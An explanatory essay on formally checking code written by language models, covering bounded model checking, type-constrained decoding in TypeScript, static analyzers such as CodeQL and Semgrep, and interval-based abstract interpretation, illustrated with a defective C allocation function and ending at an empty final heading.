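# Formally checking model-generated code in mainstream programming languages

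## What a formal check of generated code involves

Formal checking uses one program to analyze what another can do on all of its inputs, or on a stated class of them. Unlike a test suite, which runs code on inputs that someone thought of, a formal check treats the inputs as unknowns. It either proves that no values cause a given kind of failure or finds values that do. Researchers developed these techniques over several decades for code that people wrote, and now apply them to code that language models write.

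Models generate a great deal of code, at least at the companies that build them. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generates, and engineers approve, 75% of the company's new code. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus attributes more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026 to its model Claude. However, Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution and that the figure comes from internal records no outside party has verified.

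People still review much of this code, and reviewing has become the slow step. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. One response is to have a model review the code too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but a model's review that finds no bugs is weak evidence that the code is sound. As Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Model Checking*, a model can point at a suspicious line but cannot prove that a bug is absent.

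### Why check ordinary code

The model could instead write in a proof language such as Dafny or Lean, where a program can include a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. That may well be better for a new, self-contained component, but most software work involves existing code that depends on other code. For example, a change to a device driver in C has to compile with the driver's compiler, call the libraries the driver already uses, and satisfy reviewers who read C. A version in a proof language would have to be translated into C, and someone would have to trust the translator.

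Checkers for mainstream languages fit into existing compilers and build systems. In *Bounded Model Checking for LLVM*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built their checker, SeaBMC, on the intermediate code of the LLVM compiler framework, partly because this makes it easier to add verification to an existing build system. They ran it on aws-c-common, a library of C data structures that Amazon Web Services maintains and uses.

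C was not designed for proofs, which makes it harder to check formally. Priya and colleagues note that most industrial code relies on what mainstream compilers do in practice rather than on what the language standard specifies, so the builder of a checker has to choose which to model. C files also usually don't state what the code should do, which a proof language requires the programmer to specify.

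### One function and three defects

The function below allocates a block for `n` integers, fills it with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and returns it. The 4 is the size of an `int` in bytes on common machines.

```c
int *make_ramp(int n) {
    int *a = malloc(n * 4);
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) a[i] = i;
    return a;
}
```

An `int` on these machines holds at most 2,147,483,647, so the size `n * 4` overflows once `n` reaches 536,870,912. The processor typically keeps only the low 32 bits of the product. When `n` is 1,073,741,825, those bits equal 4, so `malloc` returns space for one integer and the loop attempts to write more than a billion.

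`malloc` returns a null pointer when it cannot allocate the memory, and the code does not check for this before the loop writes to `a[0]`.

The loop also runs one time too many. The condition should be `i < n`, because with `i <= n` the last write goes to `a[n]`, just past the end of the block. This happens on every successful call with a non-negative `n`, but a test may still pass because allocators commonly round sizes up, and the write then lands in padding.

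Each of these is undefined behaviour, meaning that the C standard places no requirement on what the program does afterwards. It may crash, corrupt a neighbouring object or appear to work. Compilers also optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. If a programmer tries to catch the overflow with `if (n * 4 < 0)`, the compiler may simplify the test to `if (n < 0)`, which does not detect overflow.

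A small change in the code can determine whether an overflow is undefined. Writing `sizeof(int)` in place of 4 makes the multiplication unsigned, and the standard specifies that unsigned results wrap around. The product is then well defined but may be too small. Some positive `int` values are large enough to cause this on a 32-bit machine, but none are on a 64-bit machine, so the verdict on that line depends on which machine the checker assumes.

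### Default properties and functional properties

These defects in `make_ramp` violate default safety properties, which a tool can derive from the code alone. Such properties include the absence of overflow, null-pointer writes and out-of-bounds accesses. A functional property describes what the code is supposed to do, such as "element `i` equals `i`", and a tool can check it only after a person or a model has written it down. A version of `make_ramp` that fills the block with zeros could satisfy every default safety property but violate this functional one.

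Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, has separate plugins for run-time errors and functional properties. According to *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024), the first generates goals such as "this addition does not overflow" automatically, while the second generates its goals from a specification that accompanies the code.

Proving a program's functional properties does not prove that it is safe either. Priya and colleagues give a small C program that allocates either one or two bytes with `malloc`, writes two bytes in either case, and asserts that both hold the expected values. In their basic encoding, the assertions hold on every run, even though the second write is out of bounds when the program has allocated only one byte. To catch this error, SeaBMC has to track the size of the object each pointer refers to.

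### Contracts, harnesses and models of the environment

A contract consists of a precondition, which callers must meet, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees. A reasonable contract for `make_ramp` would require `n` to lie between 0 and 536,870,911, and would guarantee that the result is either null or a block in which element `i` equals `i` for every `i` from 0 to `n` − 1. Under this contract, every caller, rather than the function, is responsible for preventing the overflow, so the callers still have to be checked.

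Contracts can be wrong, too. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues explain their contracts with a function that adds two integers and stores the sum. Its formal precondition allows values from 0 to 1000, but its English description allows values from 1 to a million. A proof against the formal contract covers 5 plus 7 but not 5000 plus 7000, which a reader of the English text would expect it to cover.

Some tools need a harness to check code against a contract. A harness is a small program that calls the code with unconstrained inputs, states assumptions about them and asserts what must hold.

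```c
int main(void) {
    int n = any_int(), k = any_int();
    assume(0 <= k && k < n && n <= 1000);
    int *a = make_ramp(n);
    if (a != NULL) assert(a[k] == k);
}
```

Here `any_int` stands for an arbitrary integer, and `assume` discards every execution in which its condition is false. Since `k` can be any position in the array, the single assertion covers all of them. The limit of 1000 keeps the check small, but the check then misses the overflow because no `n` within the limit is large enough to trigger it.

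The code being checked does not include the body of `malloc`, so the checker needs a substitute for it. An environment model, or stub, is a simplified stand-in for a library, caller, device or callee that the tool does not analyse itself. If the stub for `malloc` may return either null or a fresh block of the requested size, the checker can find the null-pointer write. If the stub always succeeds, the checker will not report that write.

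### From question to formula

Many of the tools hand the remaining question to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, and returns the values if so. The formula may involve ordinary numbers, arrays and bit-vectors, which are fixed-width integers that overflow as a processor's do. Suppose that the allocation in `make_ramp` succeeded and the block has room for exactly `n` integers. An out-of-bounds write then requires values that satisfy

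0 ≤ i, i ≤ n and i ≥ n.

The first two conditions come from the loop, and the last describes an index outside the block. The solver might return `n` = 3 and `i` = 3. These values and the path to the failing line form a counterexample. If the loop condition is corrected to `i < n`, the formula requires an `i` that is both below `n` and at least `n`. No such `i` exists, so the write is always in bounds, and "unsatisfiable" is therefore the desired result. Once each loop has been replaced by a fixed number of copies of its body, Priya and colleagues construct a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the resulting program has an execution that violates an assertion.

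### Missed defects and false alarms

A counterexample shows a failure in the checker's model of the program, and the model may allow behavior that the program does not. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a helper function, adapted from the AI-generated project VibeOS, that reads four bytes from a pointer without checking the length. If a checker assumes only that the pointer is not null, it soon finds a pointer to fewer than four readable bytes and reports an out-of-bounds read. In the packet parser that Sun and colleagues wrote around the helper, the callers test the length first, so no internal call triggers the fault as long as the input buffer is correctly described. The report is a false alarm for the current program, but the helper is public, so outside code could later pass it a short buffer.

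Model-generated functions reportedly often rely on their callers to meet safety conditions, without stating those conditions or enforcing them inside the function. If so, checking functions in isolation will produce many reports of unenforced conditions, and whether each one is a bug depends on who may call the function.

The opposite error is missing a defect. A sound analyzer misses no violation of the properties it checks, as long as its stated assumptions hold. It can be sound for memory errors without checking whether a sorting routine sorts correctly, and its guarantee no longer holds if the real `malloc` behaves differently from the stub.

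No algorithm can decide for every program whether an error of this sort can ever occur when it runs. This follows from Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Tool builders therefore have to compromise. A sound analyzer covers every real execution by also considering some impossible ones, so it raises false alarms. A heuristic bug finder uses patterns or partial data flow to report likely defects, but it can miss others and raise false alarms too. Which failing is worse depends on the use. A developer who has to read two hundred reports, most of them spurious, will probably switch the tool off. Someone who wants to merge model-written code because the tool reported nothing should worry much more about missed errors.

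### The four outcomes of a check

A check can end in four ways. It may find no violation, a result that holds only for the chosen properties, assumptions and bounds. It may report a violation, ideally with a counterexample. It may run out of time or memory, though a longer time limit or a smaller harness can resolve a timeout. Or the code may contain something the tool does not support, such as an unusual library call or inline assembly, in which case no analysis takes place and the code needs a different tool or a rewrite.

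Sun and colleagues' system records only three results: verified clean, counterexample and inconclusive. Timeouts, encoding failures and tool errors all count as inconclusive. A reported success also counts as inconclusive if no conditions were checked, because a check with no conditions always passes.

With deductive tools, a violation can be hard to tell from a timeout. Frama-C passes its goals to automatic provers that work within time limits, so an unproved goal may be false or just hard to prove. Sun and colleagues remark that deductive verification with language models typically yields no concrete counterexample when it fails, which leaves the developer to work out whether the goal was false or hard to prove.

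A study's reported pass rate can depend on how it counts undecided cases. Suppose that out of 100 functions, 60 pass, 10 show violations, and 30 are undecided because the checker times out or doesn't support the code. The pass rate is 60% of all functions, or 86% of those with a verdict.

### What each kind of tool delivers

The tools differ mainly in how much they establish when they find nothing wrong:

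- A type checker establishes that code uses values only in ways their types permit; it would reject a call that passes a structure to `make_ramp` as `n`, and it accepts the function itself with all three defects in place.
- A static analyzer examines code without running it, for instance by tracking the range of values each variable may take, and delivers a list of places where a defect is possible or likely.
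- A bounded model checker delivers either a concrete failing execution or the assurance that none exists within a stated number of loop iterations.
- An equivalence checker compares two versions of a piece of code and either establishes refinement, meaning that the rewritten version shows only behaviours that the original allowed, or returns an input on which this fails; a functional bug that both versions share goes through unreported.
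- A deductive verifier delivers a proof that code meets its contract for all inputs and any number of loop iterations, by deriving logical conditions from the code and its annotations, provided that someone supplies the contract and, for most loops, further annotations about what each iteration preserves.

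## Type-constrained decoding of TypeScript

A type checker normally runs on a finished program, but one built for the purpose can also guide a language model as it writes. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built such a system for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Earlier systems mostly enforced syntax, such as matching brackets, but about 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript generated by the six models Mündler and colleagues tested were type errors, and only 6% were syntax errors.

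### Rejecting tokens during generation

A language model writes a program in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as `return` or `num`. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoder draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The decoder repeats this until it draws a special end token, and it never checks whether the text is valid code.

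Constrained decoding adds a check between drawing a token and appending it. A completion engine checks whether the program so far, with the new token added, can be completed into a valid program. If it cannot, the decoder sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again. The decoder accepts the end token only if the program is already valid, so any program that ends with this token is valid. Redrawing takes little compute because it reuses probabilities the model has already computed.

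The official TypeScript compiler can't serve as the completion engine because it checks whole programs. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2025) gives the example of `1 + myString` where the program needs a number. This is an error if the expression ends there, but the model may be about to write `1 + myString.length`.

Mündler and colleagues therefore wrote a partial parser that reads the program character by character. It keeps track of the declared variables and their types, the type the current expression must have, and the return type of the enclosing function. It also tracks several possible readings at once. For example, if the program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, the letter `x` may be the whole first name or the start of the second.

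The hard part is deciding whether an expression of the wrong type can still turn into one of the right type. The engine treats this as a search through a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. For example, accessing the member `toString` leads from `number` to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. The search follows edges from the current type until it reaches the required type or has no edges left to try.

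Without a limit, the search might never end. TypeScript values have a `valueOf` method that returns a value of the same type, so the search could build ever more deeply nested function types. To guarantee that the search stops, the engine skips function types more complex than both the start and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type it has not yet reached. The engine remains sound, meaning it accepts only beginnings of programs that have a well-typed completion, but it is incomplete because it rejects some valid programs.

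### One line, token by token

Mündler and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that tests whether a text is an integer. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function's signature requires a boolean after `return`. The engine accepts `isNaN` because it returns a boolean, and then accepts `num` as its argument because `isNaN` takes a number. The model next writes `parseInt`, which returns a number. The engine accepts it because a later comparison such as `=== num` would produce a boolean. The first argument of `parseInt` must be a string, but the model has written `num`, a number. The engine still accepts this because the search finds that calling `toString` on `num` would produce a string.

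The engine now has to judge what may follow `num`:

- `;` breaks the syntax, because the bracket is still open.
- `ber` would complete the name `number`, which the program has not declared.
- `()` would call `num` as a function.
- `, 10)` would end the first argument while it is still a number.
- `.toString()` produces a string, so the engine accepts it.

With type constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `.toString()` instead of `, 10)`, which had kept the program from compiling. A decoder that enforced only syntax would have rejected the semicolon but allowed the other three mistakes.

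### Results on short exercises

The tests used TypeScript versions of HumanEval (159 problems) and MBPP (384 problems), two collections of short programming exercises with unit tests. The six models were three sizes of Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B, all with openly available weights and between 2 and 34 billion parameters. The models wrote functions from English descriptions, translated Python functions into TypeScript, and repaired programs that had failed to compile.

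The completion engine covers only part of TypeScript. It does not support user-defined classes, type declarations, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the file. It has 11,249 lines of Python, while the official compiler has more than 427,000 lines. To make up for these gaps, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled when generated without constraints and regenerated only the failures.

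When the models wrote code from descriptions, type-constrained decoding cut compile errors by an average of 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Perfect syntax checking would have removed only 9.0% and 4.9%. Of 636 HumanEval programs, the number that failed to compile fell from 103 to 44 for Gemma 2 2B and from 17 to 2 for Qwen2.5 32B. Many of the remaining failures were programs that the models never finished writing. In one, the engine kept CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number, and the model then produced a chain of string operations until it hit the limit.

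The share of programs passing their unit tests rose less, by 3.5% in relative terms for code written from descriptions and 5.0% for translations. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The share could not have fallen, because constrained decoding was used only to retry programs that did not compile, which had already failed their tests. Some of the gain may come from the retry itself, since the experiment does not compare it with a retry without constraints.

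Constrained generation increased the median time per problem by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Most of the checks don't change the output. With Gemma 2 2B, the engine accepted the first token drawn 99.4% of the time.

### What constraints do to the model's choices

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods without keeping the unconstrained programs that compiled. They use "alignment" to mean the overlap between the programs a model is likely to write, those the constraints permit and those the language permits. They ran the same engine and the same six models ten times at each of three temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. This produced about 57,000 programs for HumanEval and about 47,000 for MBPP, where they used only the weakest and strongest models.

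Unconstrained generation passed significantly more unit tests in 22 of the 24 settings, and the other two showed no significant difference. The HumanEval results at the lowest temperature were as follows.

| Model | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
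| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |

Biagiola and colleagues trace the loss to the engine's incompleteness. In one HumanEval solution, the model tries to call a helper named `isPalindrome` that it defines further down, which TypeScript allows but the engine doesn't support. The engine blocks the name after the model has written `is`, and the permitted name that fits is the built-in function `isNaN`. The resulting program calls `isNaN` and never uses the helper it defines, so it compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases the model repeats itself until it runs out of time or tokens.

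Such conflicts are common. The engine rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. Checking one token at a time makes this worse, because when a name is blocked, its probability passes to permitted names that start with the same characters. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives an example in which a model assigned the function `matrix_power` a probability of 0.20%, and constrained decoding raised it to 57.70%.

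Some of the loss comes from this implementation. Qwen2.5 32B lost ten percentage points on HumanEval, but only 3.5% of its constrained programs ran out of time or tokens. Engine crashes seem to explain roughly another three points, and a more reliable engine could avoid those. Biagiola and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 32B to write programs that the engine accepts. This raised its constrained score from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without constraints.

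They then tested a complete set of constraints on TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is simple enough to enforce in full. The share of files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B, a newer model that rarely makes syntax errors. But when the constraints also banned the optional space before an equals sign, that model's score fell to 1.9%.

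The two papers' results are compatible. Constraints helped when Mündler and colleagues applied them only to programs that had failed, but did harm when Biagiola and colleagues applied the same engine to all programs. The TOML results suggest that complete constraints would avoid this harm, but building a complete engine for TypeScript's complicated type system is probably infeasible.

### Compiling afterwards instead

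The simpler approach is to let the model finish, run the real compiler, and return any error messages with a request to try again. Mündler and colleagues' repair task tests this with and without constraints. They pooled the 292 HumanEval programs that had failed to compile and gave each model the code and the error. With Gemma 2 2B, 194 programs still failed without constraints and 103 with them. With Qwen2.5 32B, the counts were 36 and 13. The constrained version again included an extra attempt at each failure, so these figures probably overstate its benefit somewhat. Even without constraints, Qwen2.5 32B fixed 88% of the programs using the error message.

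Compiling after generation covers the whole language and needs no second type checker. It also works with commercial models whose interfaces return only the chosen tokens, whereas constrained decoding needs the token probabilities. Its main drawback is that each failure requires another generation. For a strong model, it seems best to compile first and use constraints, if at all, on what still fails. The official compiler should still check the result, since 0.69% of Biagiola and colleagues' constrained programs were invalid for reasons other than running out of time or tokens.

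The share of programs that fail to compile depends on the task as well as the model. Mündler and colleagues cite a benchmark of difficult Rust problems on which 18% of programs from OpenAI's o1-mini failed to compile, as did 27% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% from DeepSeek R1. Those models are several generations old, and current ones very likely do better.

### Beyond types

Other researchers have made the constraints easier to change. With ChopChop, a user supplies a grammar and functions that remove unwanted programs from a compact description of all possible completions. Nagy and colleagues used it to enforce types in a subset of TypeScript and, separately, to make a model write programs equivalent to a reference program. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) applies context-dependent constraints to a typed variant of the scripting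 language Lua.

*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) constrains C code with an SMT solver to block null-pointer dereferences, divisions by zero and reads of uninitialised variables. In `make_ramp`, it should block the write to `a[i]` until the code has tested `a` for null. It would not catch the overflow or the extra loop iteration, which are not among the three kinds of error it blocks.

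The system was tested with CodeLlama 13B on 77 tasks. Between 22% and 25% of solver queries reached the five-second limit. The system then accepted the token provisionally, so the guarantee holds only if a later query settles the matter. Blocking a single token can also come too late. After `arr[`, the decoder can go back to `arr` and write a null test, but after `*` it must name a pointer to dereference, and generation almost always got stuck there.

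### What a well-typed program guarantees

A type system is sound if an expression of a given type can only ever produce values of that type when the program runs. Mündler and colleagues took their core rules from a fragment of TypeScript that earlier researchers had proved sound. TypeScript as a whole is unsound by design, because its designers put convenience and compatibility with existing JavaScript ahead of soundness. Under the compiler's usual settings, both of these declarations pass:

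```typescript
const xs: number[] = [1, 2, 3];
const y: number = xs[3];     // undefined when the program runs
const s: string = 5 as any;  // a number when the program runs
```

Mündler and colleagues' engine accepts `as any` casts, so a program can pass its checks and still fail with a type error at runtime.

Even in a sound type system, passing the type checker is usually weak evidence that an answer is right. In one exercise, DeepSeek Coder wrote a function to find the largest divisor of a number, but the function returned nothing when its loop found no divisor, as happens for negative inputs. The constraints forced the model to add another statement, and it added `return 1`. This satisfies the type checker, which cannot check whether 1 is a sensible answer for −6.

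Rust's compiler proves more about memory. Every value has one owner, which is responsible for freeing it, and the compiler rejects any use of a variable after its value has moved to another owner. Other code can borrow the value, either through any number of read-only references or through a single writable one, and no reference may outlive the value. In safe Rust, these rules exclude use of freed memory, double frees and data races. References cannot be null, and array accesses include a bounds check that runs with the program. Here is `make_ramp` in Rust, with its loop error intact:

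```rust
fn make_ramp(n: usize) -> Vec<i32> {
    let mut a = vec![0; n];
    for i in 0..=n { a[i] = i as i32; }
    a
}
```

This compiles, but when `i` reaches `n`, the bounds check fails and the program panics, which normally means it stops with an error message. In C, the same mistake writes past the end of the block, and in TypeScript it silently makes the array one element too long. Proving that a Rust program never panics requires another tool, such as the model checker Kani.

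Rust's guarantee no longer holds if code marked `unsafe` breaks the rules. The keyword permits operations that the compiler cannot check, such as following a raw pointer or calling a C function. If the loop body were `unsafe { *a.get_unchecked_mut(i) = i as i32; }`, the program would skip the bounds check, and the last write would be undefined behaviour, as in C. Any resulting crash may come much later, in a function that contains no unsafe code.

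Almost every Rust program relies on some unsafe code, because the standard library uses it inside types such as `Vec`. A model-written program that never uses the `unsafe` keyword is therefore free of memory errors only if the unsafe code in its libraries is correct. If the model does use the keyword, a reviewer can at least search for it and start there.

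## Static analyzers graded on generated code

A type checker accepts `make_ramp` with all three of its defects. Static analyzers look for such defects, and have also become the usual way to measure how secure model-written code is. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviews nine studies of code generation from 2025. Eight scored the code with an analyzer, and four of those eight included no manual inspection. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that most security evaluations of generated code rely on static analysis alone. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), for example, grades generated C and C++ with CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield.

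### Patterns and tainted data

The simplest analyzers match patterns. Semgrep parses the code and searches it for patterns defined by rules. A rule might flag every call to `strcat`, a C function that appends one string to another without checking that there is room. This method is fast and works on code fragments, but it flags a call whether or not it is dangerous.

Taint tracking follows data through a program from a source that an outsider controls, such as a URL parameter, to a sink where the data could do harm, such as a call that opens a file. It reports any such route unless a step along the way makes the data safe. GitHub's CodeQL does this by converting the code into a database that includes a data-flow graph, then querying the database.

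In one example from *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) asked several models for a Python function that returns an image named in the URL. CodeQL flagged Gemini's version, which used the name unchecked, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` could fetch a system file. It did not flag the version from IBM's watsonx, which used a library function that prevents access outside the image folder.

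Taint tracking finds only weaknesses that someone has written a query for. CodeQL's queries found no instance of six of the twelve weaknesses that Morkonda and colleagues looked for, and three of those six had no query. Taint tracking also needs a source, a point where untrusted input enters the code. If a function takes `n` as a parameter and the file contains no caller, the analyzer has no basis for treating `n` as controlled by an outsider.

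### What matching totals can hide

Firouzi and Ghafari tested Semgrep and CodeQL against human judgment, using Python programs that GPT-4o had written for an earlier study. GPT-4o had critiqued and revised its own drafts to produce ten programs for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaw types. One reviewer labelled whether each of the 1,080 programs contained the target weakness, and a second independently labelled one program per task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

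By these labels, 61% of the programs were secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%. But according to Firouzi and Ghafari, only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels. Semgrep's total alone therefore makes it look more accurate than it was.

The totals are misleading because missed weaknesses and false alarms cancel out. The published precision (the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable programs that the tool flagged) imply roughly the following counts.

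| Per 1,000 programs | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, flagged | 211 | 133 |
| Vulnerable, not flagged | 179 | 257 |
| Secure, flagged | 189 | 67 |
| Secure, not flagged | 421 | 543 |

Semgrep flagged 400 programs, close to the 390 that were vulnerable, but almost half of the 400 were the wrong ones.

These counts also disagree with the accuracy the paper reports. The correct verdicts add up to 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, but the paper gives 65% and 61%. The difference for CodeQL is too large to be rounding, and it reverses the ranking of the two tools. Both tools do poorly on either set of figures, since labelling every program secure would match 61% of the labels.

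Running CodeQL as well as Semgrep catches few additional vulnerable programs. CodeQL caught 34% of them and Semgrep 54%, but both caught the same 30%, so together they caught about 58%. One program that both missed was supposed to redirect users only to addresses at example.com. It matched the address against a pattern but never checked the host name, so `https://example.com@evil.com` might pass. A browser treats the part before the @ as a user name and goes to evil.com. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks", the model found the remaining flaws and fixed them.

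The labels cover only each task's target weakness, so a program labeled "secure" may contain others. Nobody checked the tools' many reports of other weaknesses. The result also comes from one older model and short Python tasks. Recall can be very different on other benchmarks. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that analyzers flagged about 5% of the insecure programs on one benchmark, but 80–94% on another whose builders used analyzer reports to construct it.

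### A solver behind a pattern match

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) claim to replace this guesswork with proof. They founded Cobalt AI and checked the code with its tool, COBALT, so they have a commercial interest in showing that other tools fall short.

In one study, seven models each answered 500 prompts on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of the strongest available. The analyzer COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The paper describes 1,055 findings as formally proven because Z3, an SMT solver, returned values that satisfied a formula. At least about 900 of the roughly 1,950 flagged programs were therefore flagged by pattern matching alone.

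To check for integer overflow, COBALT first uses a pattern to find allocations such as `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` that have no overflow guard. It then uses Z3 to search for an unsigned 32-bit `n` where `n * 4 < n`, with the product wrapping at 2³². Z3 finds a solution such as `n` = 2³⁰ + 1, the value that made `make_ramp` allocate space for a single integer, because the product 2³² + 4 wraps to 4.

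The arithmetic is correct, but the formula takes only the element size from the program, so Z3 returns the same verdict for every matched allocation with 4-byte elements. Any evidence that one program is vulnerable and another is not has to come from the pattern match.

Whether the program can fail depends partly on the width of the multiplication. With `sizeof(int)` on a 64-bit machine, no positive `int` makes the product wrap, because the compiler multiplies in `size_t`, a 64-bit type. The witness then produces a request for 4,294,967,300 bytes, and a negative `n` produces a request too large for `malloc` to satisfy. If `n` is itself a `size_t`, overflow is possible again, but only for values such as 2⁶² + 1. If the code computes `n * 4` with an `int`, as `make_ramp` does, the multiplication overflows on both 32-bit and 64-bit machines, and COBALT's finding is correct.

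The formula should also include conditions checked earlier in the function. If the function returns when `n` exceeds 1000, the formula should include `n <= 1000`. The product is then at most 4000 and never less than `n`, so the formula has no solution. COBALT's formula cannot include such a condition, so the pattern has to match the test by its syntactic form.

Callers can also rule out the witness, as the packet parser's length tests did for its unchecked helper function. One benchmark prompt asks for a C function that reads `n` integers from a file and returns them in an array. The prompt specifies no caller, so a warning about large `n` is reasonable, especially if the code might run on a 32-bit device. But "proven exploitable" overstates the result, because a proof would require a formula that includes the path to the allocation and the calls that lead there, as a bounded model checker's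 whole-program query does.

Blain and Noiseux picked seven findings, wrote a small program to trigger each one, and report that six produced faults. Only four of the six were memory errors, and one of those was an oversized allocation request. The other two were a password recovered from a weak hash and a database query that an attacker could alter. In the seventh case, Python blocked the attack. These tests show that some of the flagged code fails on chosen inputs, but seven hand-picked cases can't establish how many of the other findings are real. Passing the witness directly to a function also doesn't show that a real caller could do so.

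### The 97.8% and the self-review

The claim that other tools miss 97.8% of proven vulnerabilities comes from an earlier set of 250 programs, which five models wrote from 50 prompts. COBALT reported 90 "proven" findings in that set. Semgrep, Bandit, Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer, FlawFinder and CodeQL together flagged two of these programs, both because they contained `strcat`.

The comparison treats COBALT's findings as the truth, with no independent labels, so it cannot detect COBALT's false alarms. If an allocation can't overflow on the target machine, a tool that reports nothing is correct, but the comparison counts it as having missed a vulnerability. Blain and Noiseux note that CodeQL's overflow queries need a tainted source or a known unsafe pattern, and a standalone function may contain neither. 22 of the 90 programs are in Python, whose integers grow as needed instead of wrapping,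 so the overflow formula, the only one given in the paper, cannot apply to them.

In another experiment, each model reviewed its own code from these findings for vulnerabilities. The models flagged 70 of 89 programs (78.7%), but the review included no clean programs, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models can recognize these weaknesses but fail to apply that knowledge when writing code. That may be true, and explicitly asking for secure code lowered COBALT's vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

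In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) asked four older open models to judge C programs. The models were very poor at detecting errors, and some strongly favored one answer regardless of the code.

Blain and Noiseux argue that their approach is necessary because detecting these overflows takes arithmetic that other static tools don't do. Pattern-matching tools don't do it, but a family of analyzers has done such arithmetic for decades, and none of the six tools belongs to that family.

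### Running a program on intervals

These analyzers use abstract interpretation, a theory Cousot and Cousot published in 1977. The analyzer runs a program on sets of values instead of one value at a time. The simplest useful sets are intervals. If `x` is in [0, 99], then `x + 1` is in [1, 100]. If every step includes all the values the real program could produce, an error that never appears in the analysis can't happen in the program.

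When two paths meet, the analyzer joins their intervals into the smallest one that covers both. If one branch sets `x` to 1 and the other sets it to 5, the join is [1, 5]. This includes 3, which `x` never equals, so a later division by `x - 3` would raise a false alarm.

Loops need one more idea. Consider this code, which fills an array of 100 elements:

```c
int a[100];
int i = 0;
while (i < 100) {
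    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The analyzer repeatedly computes which values `i` may have at the top of the loop by joining the starting value 0 with the values from the end of the body. The upper bound would rise by one each round, so analyzing a loop with an unknown limit could take almost indefinitely. Widening prevents this by moving a bound that keeps growing straight to an extreme, here the largest `int`, written as max below.

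| Round | Top of the loop | Inside, after `i < 100` | After `i = i + 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| 2, after a join | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 2] |
| 3, after widening | [0, max] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] |
| 4, after narrowing | [0, 100] | [0, 99] | [1, 100] |

In round 3, joining [1, 100] with the starting value gives [0, 100], which lies inside [0, max]. The analyzer has therefore covered every iteration and can stop. Inside the loop `i` is at most 99, so every write to `a[i]` is in bounds. Round 4 is an optional step called narrowing, which replaces `max` with the limit of 100 just computed. The analyzer can then conclude that `i` is exactly 100 when the loop ends. If the condition were `i <= 100`, the interval inside the loop would be [0, 100] and the analyzer would correctly report a possible write past the end of the array.

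The same method handles the allocation in `make_ramp`. If `n` can be any `int`, `n * 4` can be as large as 8,589,934,588, which does not fit in an `int`, so the analyzer reports a possible overflow. If an earlier test limits `n` to between 0 and 1000, the product is at most 4000 and the analyzer reports nothing. The analysis accounts for the type and the earlier test, both of which COBALT's formula leaves out.

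### A false alarm and how to remove it

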